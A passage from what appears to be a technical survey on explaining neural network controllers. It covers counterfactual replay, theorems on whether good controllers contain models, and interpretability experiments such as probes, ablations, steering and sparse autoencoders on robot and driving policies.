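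In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, even though those two alone wouldn't cause it. An engineer needs a sufficient set, such as 3, 5 and 6, to reproduce the fault for debugging, and a necessary set, such as 1 and 3, to prevent it.

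Nineteen obstacles have more than half a million subsets, so instead of testing every one, Yaacov and colleagues remove random groups of obstacles in 50 simulated runs and note which removals prevent the crash. An obstacle ranks higher if it belongs to a smaller group whose removal prevented the crash. They then remove obstacles in that order until the crash disappears, and put back any that made no difference.

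The algorithm was tested on neural controllers in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes on each of 15 track set-ups and 15 to 19 obstacles per track. The obstacle the car hit had to stay in place, because removing it would trivially prevent the crash. The algorithm always needed fewer simulated runs than checking every set of obstacles from the smallest up. On one track with 18 obstacles it needed 76 runs instead of 301, but on another with 19 obstacles it needed 324 instead of 340.

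The researchers also used necessary sets to find the smallest shift of the obstacles that would avoid a crash, with 400 runs for each search. In the simpler simulator, their method and a random search both always succeeded, but their method found smaller shifts. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, its average shift was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF, a method that learns from past passes and failures, and 1.03 for the random search.

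In this definition, "preventing the crash" means only that the car no longer hits the same obstacle, so a set of obstacles can count as necessary even if the car then hits a different one. The method also assumes that the obstacles are the only thing that varies between runs. With random gusts or noisy sensors, a single run would no longer be enough to tell whether a set of obstacles causes a crash.

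### What a simulator makes possible, and what its errors do

If the original run took place in a simulator, the analyst can rewind it, as Déletang and colleagues did, and the replay can be exact. The analyst then does not need to infer the disturbances or assume anything about Gumbel distributions, but the simulator must keep its random draws aligned after the action is changed. If a different action makes the program draw one extra random number, every later disturbance will differ.

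For a run on a real machine, the analyst has to infer the disturbances with a model, so errors in the model lead to errors in the inferred disturbances. Suppose that the actuator in the small plant above delivers only 80% of each command, but the analyst models it as delivering 100%. The inferred disturbances are then 0.5 and 0.2, while the true ones were 0.3 and 0.05. The model still reproduces the log perfectly, because the inferred disturbances make up the difference, and they would do so for any assumed actuator strength. A perfect fit to the logged run is therefore no evidence that the replay is right.

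With a first action of −2, the true states would have been 0.7 and 0.47, while the model gives 0.5 and 0.45. Feedback reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.02 by the second step. If the analyst repeats the logged second action instead, the error stays at 0.2. In a well-damped loop, a replay can therefore stay close to the truth even if the model is inaccurate, but near the angle beyond which the motor can't save the rod, a small error can change whether the replayed rod falls. Repeating the replay with several plausible actuator strengths would show how much the answer depends on the assumed strength.

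Counterfactual estimates can mislead when the model leaves out a variable. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a good treatment policy. They then removed the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the records, learned a model from the remaining data, and derived a new treatment policy from that model. Replaying the patients' histories in the model made the new policy look better than the original, as did two standard methods of estimating its return. When both policies were tested in the full simulator, the new one did worse.

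The replays did help to find the fault. In about 10% of the histories, the patient had died but the model's most common counterfactual outcome was survival. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Patients in the simulator go home once all four vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped, but with glucose missing, the model's discharge rule depended only on the other three signs and on treatment having stopped. Its replays therefore ended in a quick discharge, which a doctor with the patient's chart could recognise as wrong.

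## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

To replay a run with a different action, an investigator has to supply a model of the plant. If the network contains one, an explanation could draw on it. An operator who asks why the cart moved right could read the network's prediction of what the push would do, and an investigator could compare that prediction with what happened. If the network contains no model, a search for such predictions will find nothing, or only what the analyst has read into the network. Researchers often cite two older theorems to argue that a good controller must contain a model, and stronger results about learned agents have been proved since 2024.

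### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system whose state s varies with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that responds with an action r. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. They call a regulator optimal if its outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

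which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a fixed rule, r = h(s).

To prove it, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Using one action slightly more and the other slightly less can make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, a shift to 60:40 lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97. But an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy as low as possible, so all the actions it uses in one state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore use just one of them in each state without changing the outcome, which gives a fixed rule.

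Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's actions. They admit that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls theirs perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. A regulator would count as a model even if it just copied its input to its output or took the same action in every state. The proof also requires the regulator to have perfect information about the system's state, which few controllers have. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good control either, since a controller that lets the rod drop to the right every time has an entropy of zero.

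Wentworth's repair adds a second round of information: the regulator receives some data and stores a summary of it before learning which task it has to do. For example, a controller might read its sensors before it receives its target. Suppose two sets of readings imply different probabilities for the plant's state. If the possible targets are varied enough, at least one of them requires different actions in the two cases, so the stored summaries must differ. If the readings imply the same probabilities, storing any difference between them would waste memory. An optimal regulator that uses as little memory as possible therefore stores exactly the probabilities of the plant's states given the readings.

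That is a model in a much more natural sense, but training usually doesn't push networks to store as little as possible, so a network with spare memory could keep the raw readings instead. The stored probabilities describe the plant's current state, so they cover how it responds to actions only if that state includes facts such as the rod's weight.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model. They look for a set of acceptable joint states of controller and plant that the closed loop never leaves. When the controller's memory is in state x, an observer can interpret the controller as believing that the plant is in one of the states paired with x in that set. These beliefs always update consistently as new readings arrive.

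The theorem even covers a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that some models are trivial. Someone explaining a network must also already have a model of the plant to find the set of joint states, so the attributed beliefs can't reveal anything about the plant that the analyst didn't supply.

### The internal model principle

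In control engineering, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved a more precise result in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. It applies to linear controllers that hold their target exactly, even when the system they control changes slightly. Such a controller needs feedback from the variable it regulates, and the feedback loop must contain a model of the outside signals, meaning the disturbances and the changing targets.

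Take the heated room again, where the temperature error y is the disturbance d plus the heating adjustment u, and the rule u = −9y left a tenth of the disturbance in place. Now let the controller adjust its previous command at each step:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − 0.5yₜ

With d constant, the error halves at every step and approaches zero. The controller is an integrator, because its command accumulates past errors. Here is what remains of a 5-degree disturbance under three rules, with the heater at full strength and at half strength:

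| Rule | Final error, full strength | Final error, half strength |
|---|---|---|
| u = −9y | 0.5 degrees | 0.9 degrees |
| u = −d, with d measured directly | 0 | 2.5 degrees |
| Integrator | 0 | 0 |

Only the integrator holds the target exactly in both cases, and a controller that reads only the error must contain one to do so. Once the error is zero, the command must stay at −5 if the disturbance is 5 degrees and at −3 if it is 3 degrees. The controller's input is zero either way, so the difference must come from a stored value that stays constant by itself. That value follows the same equation as the disturbance, "next equals present", and in this sense it is a model of the disturbance.

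The stored command is not a model of the room or the heater. With the heater at half strength, the stored command settles at −10, although the disturbance is still 5 degrees. An analyst who read it as the controller's estimate of the disturbance would be wrong by a factor of two.

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extends the idea beyond linear systems. If the controller responds to the outside world only when it misses its target, and the regulation is perfect, then under certain technical conditions the controller's dynamics include a faithful copy of the dynamics that generate the outside signal. For instance, a controller needs an oscillator with a given frequency to cancel a disturbance that rises and falls at that frequency.

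Such a model can take the form of a chemical concentration. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Eduardo Sontag discusses a mathematical model of the bacterium *E. coli* in which the activity that controls its motors returns to the same level after the concentration of a chemical outside changes and then stays constant. The integrator in this mathematical model is the total concentration of certain receptors, which changes at a rate equal to the error.

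Because of the principle, an analyst knows to look for an integrator in a network that removes constant offsets completely. A network that only keeps the error small, as u = −9y does, does not need one.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. On Thobani's account, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The integrator's stored value guides the heating, but it is hard to read as a prediction of anything in the room.

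### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result with a much stronger notion of model. The environment is a set of variables, each of which depends probabilistically on its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, which earns a score. The environment changes when someone sets variables to new values, shifts them, or mixes several such changes at random. The agent is told which change applies.

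If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions almost always determine the whole causal structure behind the score, including the probabilities. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine that structure approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small.

The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an alarm must signal either "leak" or "no leak" for a pipe it can't observe, and scores a point when it is right. At high pressure the probability of a leak is 0.8, but the analyst doesn't know this. The analyst tells the alarm that there is a probability of 1 − q that someone has sealed the pipe. This makes the probability of a leak 0.8q, so an optimal alarm signals "leak" only while 0.8q is above 0.5. The analyst lowers q from 1, sees the signal change at q = 0.625, and calculates the original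 probability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar test at low pressure shows how much pressure affects the probability of a leak.

Richens and Everitt mention the plasma networks of Degrave and colleagues as an example of controlling a system that people don't yet fully understand. They suggest one can always extract an interpretable causal model from a controller that is capable and robust enough. But their proof assumes that the controller's decision doesn't affect the environment, which rules out every closed loop. They expected that this assumption could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

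The requirement of near-optimal decisions is a bigger obstacle, because feedback lets a controller cope with changes without identifying them. The integrator uses the same rule to bring the room to its target whether the heater has full or half strength, so the rule can't reveal the heater's strength. An optimal controller would remove the error in one step by changing its command by −y at full strength and −2y at half strength, so its rule would reveal the strength. A controller that copes well with changes may therefore contain much less of a model than one that responds optimally to each of them.

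### Agents that reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal as input, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

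Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then an analyst can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The analyst can estimate the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot moves forward with probability 0.7 when commanded, and otherwise its wheels slip. The agent can meet the goal either by starting with action L and then moving forward at most k times in ten attempts, or by starting with action R and then moving forward more than k times. For k = 6, the second option succeeds with probability 0.65, so a good agent starts with R. For k = 7, the first option succeeds with probability 0.62, so it starts with L. The analyst sees the switch at 7 out of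 10 and estimates P, the probability of moving forward, as 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment. The robot never has to move, because the analyst only needs the first action that the policy chooses for each goal.

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21. If δ is 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.15 at that depth and about 0.015 at depth 2,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error could be about ten times P at depth 21, and about as large as P even at depth 2,001. A certifier who worries about rare failures therefore can't assume that a capable agent has learned how likely they are.

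Richens and colleagues tested a simpler form of the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. They also proved that nothing about the probabilities can be learned from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead.

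The result shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the network uses this information to plan, or where in the network it is. The guarantee also concerns the true environment, but an investigator may want to know what the controller wrongly expected. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover an agent's own model, right or wrong, but only if we assume that the agent has one and acts almost consistently with it.

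### Extensions in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes several of these assumptions. It covers agents that act partly at random and observe only part of the state, and it needs far fewer goals. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, although its policy gives a less accurate estimate of it.

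*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the either-or goals, and treats each goal as a bet. In the robot example with k = 6, the two options have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. An agent that chooses the worse one a tenth of the time loses about 5% of the best possible success rate. An agent that loses little on average must therefore choose the better option most of the time, except where the odds are nearly even.

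Nayebi shows that when an agent observes only part of the state, good performance no longer determines the transition probabilities. But it does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for clearly different bets. Nayebi also proves that even perfect transition probabilities generally don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions about a past run, because many causal models fit the same probabilities, as in Oberst and Sontag's example. So even an investigator who extracted a complete model from a plasma network would need assumptions about the role of chance to replay a run.

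*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent performs equally well on all tasks, so it tests the model one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. This suits real controllers better than assuming uniform capability, since they may have learned some parts of a plant well and others hardly at all.

### Which controllers meet the assumptions

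A controller that only stabilises one plant doesn't need a detailed model of it. The rule u = 11θ + 2ω keeps the rod's angle under control for any rod length and any gravity below 11 metres per second squared, so no one could recover either value from the rule. Its success shows only that gravity is below that limit. A network trained to balance a rod may learn more than this, but the task doesn't require it to.

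The plasma networks on TCV and DIII-D come somewhat closer, because they take targets as inputs and so pursue more than one goal. But the targets are all similar, such as a shape or a position, and an analyst can't give these networks an either-or goal about ten attempts. The plasma's state is also continuous, and the sensors measure only part of it. The theorems therefore don't show that these networks contain a model of the plasma, and analysts can't apply the extraction method to them in its current form.

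Controllers with memory that engineers train on many versions of a plant, such as rods of different weights, are better candidates. If the best push differs clearly between the versions, Nayebi's results suggest that a controller that does well on all of them must store something that distinguishes them. An analyst would then have a specific variable to look for, but the theorems don't specify how the network represents it, so finding it requires experiments on the network's internals.

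## What has been found inside neural controllers?

A neural network controller passes its sensor readings through layers of units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before, and the last layer gives the command. Anything the controller tracks that its sensors don't report directly, such as the weight of a rod, it must track in these activations. Researchers look for this information by reading the activations during a run, or by changing them and watching what the plant does.

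### Probes, ablations and edits

A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact about the plant from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. An ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. An activation edit sets the activation to a chosen value or adds to it. Researchers call this steering when the aim is to produce a particular behaviour. A sparse autoencoder lets researchers ablate or amplify one feature instead of one unit.

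Probes give associations, while ablations and edits are interventions. In a closed loop, an intervention has to be tested over a whole run, because its eventual effect can differ from its immediate one. Suppose an edit inside a pendulum controller with the rule u = 20θ + 2ω adds a constant rightward push of 1 metre per second squared. The next command is further to the right, but pushing right tips the rod to the left, so the controller starts pushing left. The loop settles with the rod leaning 5.6 degrees to the left and the cart accelerating left at 0.96 metres per second squared, so someone who looked only at the next command would get the cart's direction wrong.

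Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022). They trained simulated cars to cross an intersection on a grid, each deciding at every step whether to go or stop. They also trained a probe to predict from a car's activations whether another car was next to the intersection. When they hid all other traffic from one car, only 86% of runs ended without a collision.

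To repair this, they adjusted the blinded car's activations at every step to bring the probe's answer closer to the truth. The share of runs without a collision typically rose above 99%, about the same as with working sensors. The edit supplied only the fact that another car was there, and the rest of the network used it to decide whether to stop or go. This is good evidence that the network used the information, though choosing between two actions on a grid is much simpler than driving.

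### Mazes and Sokoban

In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went.

Sokoban is a harder test because it rewards planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, with no search procedure built in. The agent has three layers of memory and updates them three times before each move, which gives it a chance to revise a plan.

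The researchers guessed that each position in the agent's memory corresponds to a square on the board. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, how the agent would later move onto it and in which direction the agent would later push a box off it. They tested the probes on 1,000 games and compared them with probes given the picture of the board instead of the agent's memory, because a probe could work out part of the solution by itself.

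The probes used to display the agent's plans read the memory at only one square at a time. If their separate outputs form a sensible route for a box, the agent must have assembled that route, not the probes. The researchers also edited the plans, and this affected the agent's moves, so the plans are not just a by-product.

Both networks receive a picture of a grid and preserve its layout internally, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. A tokamak controller that reads magnetic sensors has no such layout to guide the search.

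### Single units that move a robot

Researchers have matched units to continuously changing quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, by comparing their frequencies over time. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), researchers recorded five runs of a trained controller and computed which frequencies were present at each moment in every unit's activation and in every measured movement, such as speed or turning rate. For each movement, they chose the unit with the most similar frequency pattern. They used the relative timing of the two signals to determine whether a positive activation should increase or reduce the movement. A person could then press a key to hold the unit at a fixed value.

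They trained a driving network on 50 simulated roads with light traffic and tested it on 20 new ones with more cars, traffic cones and broken-down vehicles:

| Who drives | Runs that reached the destination | Collisions per run | Steps with human input per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Network, with a person taking the wheel when needed | 92% | 0.32 | 31 |
| Network, with a person activating units when needed | 95% | 0.05 | 3 |
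| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 406 |

The last column understates the effort, since the person had to watch the road throughout. The method also helped a four-legged robot that had learned to walk without seeing its surroundings. When a person activated its units for speed and turning, the robot got 2.6 times as far through a field of obstacles as it did alone, and nearly as far as a robot trained there with vision.

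The person made the decisions in these tests, but the results show that the chosen units move the car and the robot in the intended way over whole runs. In another test, an automatic PID controller set the activation of a robot's turning unit to keep the robot on a target heading. This method was about as precise as using the network's own input for turning. Because the PID controller keeps correcting the error, the unit only has to turn the robot in roughly the right direction, so the result doesn't prove that the unit represents only turning.

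### Phases of running in HalfCheetah

Running consists of repeated phases, such as landing on one leg and pushing off. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato looked for these phases in one network trained to run in HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026). They collected 5,000 steps, placed similar states close together on a two-dimensional map, and grouped them into clusters. They tried 2 to 20 clusters and chose ten, because that number made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one.

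From each of nine of the ten clusters, the runner moved to one particular cluster more than 70% of the time. The exception was cluster 5, in which the runner takes off. It then moved to cluster 0 in 276 cases, completing a short cycle of six phases, and to cluster 6 in 244 cases, beginning a detour through a second landing and jump. Yasui and colleagues then fitted a simple additive model to the network's commands in each phase. These models accounted for 61% to 90% of the variation. Before the detour, the commands depended more strongly on how fast the body was pitching.

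The researchers conclude that the network has acquired these phases internally, but their evidence doesn't show this because they clustered the states of the body, not the network's activations. The network also has no memory, so the positions and speeds of the legs carry the phase from one step to the next, much as an agent's position in a corridor stored a cue in the experiments of Déletang and colleagues. The phases are a useful description of the closed loop, but any runner with a steady gait would probably show some. The link between pitching and the detour is also only an association. Changing the pitch rate at take-off and seeing whether the runner switches cycles would test whether pitching causes the detour.

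### Steering robots through words

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers start with a large network already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion weights, and π0.5 has 3 billion. In π0.5, the vision-language part passes information to a separate "action expert" that generates the motor commands.

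In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used the models' language training to find out what units do. In certain layers, each unit adds a fixed vector to a running total that determines the output. Comparing that vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words the unit makes more likely. Although the models now output only robot actions, the vectors of many units still match groups of related words. The researchers selected groups of units associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and fixed their activations during runs.

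In simulation, OpenVLA performed ten long tasks, with ten runs per task and setting. The robot's hand moved 28% further on average with the "fast" units active than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to large across settings. When a real arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, activating units for "low" produced the lowest path and had a stronger effect than adding the word to the instruction. Activating units for "high" made little difference compared with no steering.

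In the real-arm test of speed, Häon and colleagues computed the steered commands at every step but carried out only the unsteered ones, so that they could compare settings fairly. They found that the "slow" setting would have commanded smaller movements in the states the unsteered robot reached. A robot that obeyed those commands would have reached other states, where the effect might have been different. The main results also concern how the robot moved, so they don't show whether steering reduces the number of tasks completed.

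### Replaying one task during another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) made a much larger edit. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then copied them into the model at every step while it faced a different scene and instruction. They tested five vision-language-action models and one robot model without language, and the whole study took more than 420,000 runs. For each step, they checked whether the resulting command was closer to the one from the recorded task or to the one the model would normally give for the new task.

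| Model | Success at the task in front of the robot | Commands closer to the recorded task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 0% | 99.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52.1% |

The last column leaves out near-ties, which make up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA. With near-ties included, the top three models range from 52.8% to 99.6%. The edit destroyed performance in every model, but it switched GR00T and SmolVLA to the recorded task only a little more than half the time.

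Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. With the activations from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs, even though it was instructed to put a toy in a bowl. When the tasks were reversed, it switched in 18 of 26 runs. It never switched without the edit, and random edits of the same size caused one switch in 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 runs with the edit.

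They conclude that the model has learned motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why these robots often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The edit is poor evidence for this conclusion. In π0.5, it overwrites the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with a recording at every step, so the current camera image can barely affect the command. The robot would follow the recording even if the intact model understood the scene perfectly. The random edits show that the recording's content matters, but they don't address this objection. In the real-arm test, the unedited model did reach for the moved object.

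Their experiments with instructions are more informative because they leave the rest of the loop intact. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 93% to 6% on tasks where the same scene allows several goals, but only from 91% to 32% on tasks where the scene makes the goal clearer. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Yet probes classified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy from the activations of every model that takes instructions. The models therefore hold information about the instruction that often has little influence on what the robot does, so a successful probe is not enough to explain a controller.

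### Sparse autoencoders tied to events

In language models, researchers often name a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it. A robot's output is a stream of motor commands, which provides much less information for naming features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses events in the robot's movement. An algorithm picks out key moments in the path of the robot's hand, such as when it stops descending and starts to lift. It then groups similar moments from different runs, using the camera image, the state of the gripper and the time. Features score highly if their activity spikes or switches at these moments.

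They then zeroed one high-scoring feature at a time and let the robot carry out whole tasks in simulation. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The ranges cover several layers:

| Place in the model | Success with no edit | After removing a feature tied to events | After removing a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
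| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity helped identify which features mattered. Removing features that were simply very active around the same events reduced performance by only about four percentage points. In the action expert, removing any very active feature ruined the run, whether or not the feature was related to events. Removing a feature chosen for its link to one task also harmed other tasks nearly as much, so these features are probably part of a mechanism that many movements share.

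Scaling a feature instead of removing it gave finer control. In one task, making a feature in the action expert 1.5 times as strong raised a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and the robot succeeded in all 30 runs. In another task, scaling a different feature added 7.2 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in all 20 runs. These are the clearest cases of steering a vision-language-action model without making it fail the task. But the researchers screened six features for each task to find them, and the first came from the random comparison group, so its effect is not evidence that the scoring method works.

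Jin and colleagues asked the model, controlling a real robot arm, to approach either red or yellow packets of chips. Weakening selected features in the last layer they tested left the hand further from the requested packet. They could not reliably choose which colour the robot would approach, and they kept the edits small because stronger ones can cause large, sudden movements. They can tell when a feature is active and what goes wrong without it, but they say its meaning remains unclear. Grant and colleagues describe related work in which other groups changed which object π0.5 picked up, or made a model succeed more often by pushing one layer's activity towards that seen in successful runs.

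An autoencoder only approximates the activations it describes, so before trusting its features, researchers should test how well the robot performs when it runs on the approximation. Jin and colleagues did this with OpenVLA. At layer 24, the approximation captured 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 68% to almost zero. At layer 31, the success rate fell to 35%. OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose a different value, and the errors build up over the run. The success rate of π0.5, whose actions are continuous, stayed above 95%.

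But π0.5's success rate fell from 90% to 3% when Grant and colleagues averaged its activations over the 50 steps of each planned movement before applying an autoencoder. The approximation still captured more than 95% of the variation in the averaged activations, but averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and letting go of it. As with the gap between action fidelity and closed-loop fidelity, a close match to the network's averaged activations did not preserve the controller's performance.

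### Networks built to be legible

Developers can choose a network design that makes meaningful parts more likely, instead of searching an ordinary network for them. A neural circuit policy is a small network with memory whose sparse wiring imitates a worm's nervous system. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared this design with five other kinds of small network on a pendulum, HalfCheetah and simulated driving from camera images.

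One study measured disentanglement, meaning how closely units and behaviours match one to one. Since nobody knows in advance what behaviours a controller has learned, the study fitted a decision tree that predicts each unit's activation from the state of the system being controlled. Each path through the tree counts as a behaviour, such as "near upright and turning clockwise". The study then scored each behaviour by its mutual information gap, which is how much more the most informative unit reveals about the behaviour than the second most informative unit does.

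Neural circuit policies had the largest gap on all three tasks. The gap was 0.37 on the pendulum, against 0.23 to 0.31 for the other networks, and 0.39 in driving, against 0.14 to 0.20. In HalfCheetah, describing each of their units took about four paths, compared with almost six for the other networks. One unit followed the phases of the gait. Another was most active when the runner was about to trip or flip over, so an engineer could monitor it for early signs of a fall.

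Wang and colleagues also found that networks with a larger gap tended to have shorter explanations. This result is partly circular, since the same trees define both the behaviours and the length of the explanations. They relied on an earlier study for the claim that people prefer shorter explanations, and did not ask anyone to interpret these networks. They changed nothing inside the networks, so the unit that is active before a fall may be triggering a recovery, contributing to the fall or doing neither.

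Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested the parts they found. They gave each unit a position on a plane and added a training penalty that grows with the strength and length of each connection. During training, they also occasionally swapped the positions of units to shorten important connections. The networks then tended to split into modules, groups of units connected mainly to one another. They used an algorithm to find the modules by combining connection strength with the similarity of the units' activity.

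Researchers trained agents to reach a goal in small grid worlds, some with moving obstacles. The modules in the agents' networks divided the work by direction, with one for left and right and another for up and down. To test this, the researchers disabled one module at a time by setting all of its weights to −50, and ran 10,000 episodes. In one network, disabling the vertical module cut the share of vertical moves from 51% to 2%, and success fell from 94% to 35%. The agent still moved sensibly left and right, and it seldom ended up at the wrong target. When the researchers instead reversed the sign of the module's weights, the agent moved the wrong way and succeeded only 14% of the time.

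When the modules appeared, success had fallen by 11% to 13% in the two tasks with obstacles, but by under 1% in the third. The networks were also about a tenth of their original size or smaller, which makes them easier to interpret even without the modules.

Soligo and colleagues also applied the penalty to Pong. The paddle moves along only one line, so training produced a single sparse module instead of several. One version won every game with 37 weights, down from 435. This was few enough for them to see that the agent relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, which indicates where the ball is because the opponent always follows it. The agent could therefore fail against an opponent that plays differently, much as de Haan and colleagues' driving network depended on a brake light.

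The sparse network confirmed a flaw that another group had already reported in 2024. Soligo and colleagues inferred the flaw from the network's connections and did not report games against a different opponent. They fixed it by training new agents that never receive the opponent's position, and some of these still won every game. Few of the other findings have led to a specific change in a controller.

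### When an ablation changes nothing

Removing part of a controller often has no visible effect. Across the models that Grant and colleagues studied, ablating a single feature did not affect success in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried. The feature may be unimportant in these cases, but there are at least two other explanations.

Edits to a network's memory can fail because the network holds the same information in several places. Tucker and colleagues measured this in an agent that avoids obstacles on a grid. They split its memory into two halves and estimated that each held 0.7 nats of information about nearby obstacles (a nat is about 1.4 bits), while the whole memory held only 0.8. The halves were therefore largely copies of each other. A probe can learn to read one copy while the network acts on the other, and editing the copy that the probe reads then does nothing.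 To reduce this risk, Tucker and colleagues randomly hid parts of the memory while training the probe, which forced it to use all the copies. This often made their edits more effective, though not in every task.

The other explanation is feedback. Suppose that in the pendulum controller u = 20θ + 2ω, one unit supplies half of the response to the lean. Without it, the rule is u = 10θ + 2ω. The rod stays up because 10 is still above g, but a small lean takes 6.6 seconds to halve instead of 0.7. In the controller u = 11θ + 2ω, losing a unit that supplies 2θ reduces the response to the lean by less than a fifth, but the rod falls because 9 is below g. An ablation test that measures only whether the rod stays up would therefore identify only the second unit as important, even though the first supplies more of the response.

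An analyst can tell the two explanations apart by first applying the ablation to recorded states, without running the plant. If the commands hardly change, the rest of the network is compensating for the missing part. If the commands change but a run with the ablation still succeeds, feedback is correcting the difference, and a finer measure such as recovery time should reveal the ablation's effect. In the bowl experiment, for example, the success rate alone would have missed the extra lift.

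It is also unclear how far these findings apply to other controllers. The HalfCheetah phases come from a single trained network. Zeroing any one layer of X-VLA reduces its success to zero, whereas SmolVLA keeps most of its success on three of four sets of tasks after losing a layer of its action expert. Grant and colleagues compared models only in simulation, and their real-arm replay used one model and one pair of tasks.

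None of these studies examines the internals of a controller for an industrial plant or a plasma, though such networks can be much easier to search. The DIII-D controller described by Subbotin and colleagues, for example, has only 256 hidden units. Ablating each unit in turn would take 256 simulated discharges, and ablating every pair, to find units that compensate for each other, would take 32,640.

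## What do explanations add to proofs, tests and runtime guards in safety-critical use?

Engineers can learn a good deal about a controller's safety without explaining its network. They can test the closed loop in many simulated runs, prove that it has a certain property, or add a guard that blocks dangerous commands. The value of an explanation in safety-critical use depends on what these methods don't cover.

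### Proofs of stability

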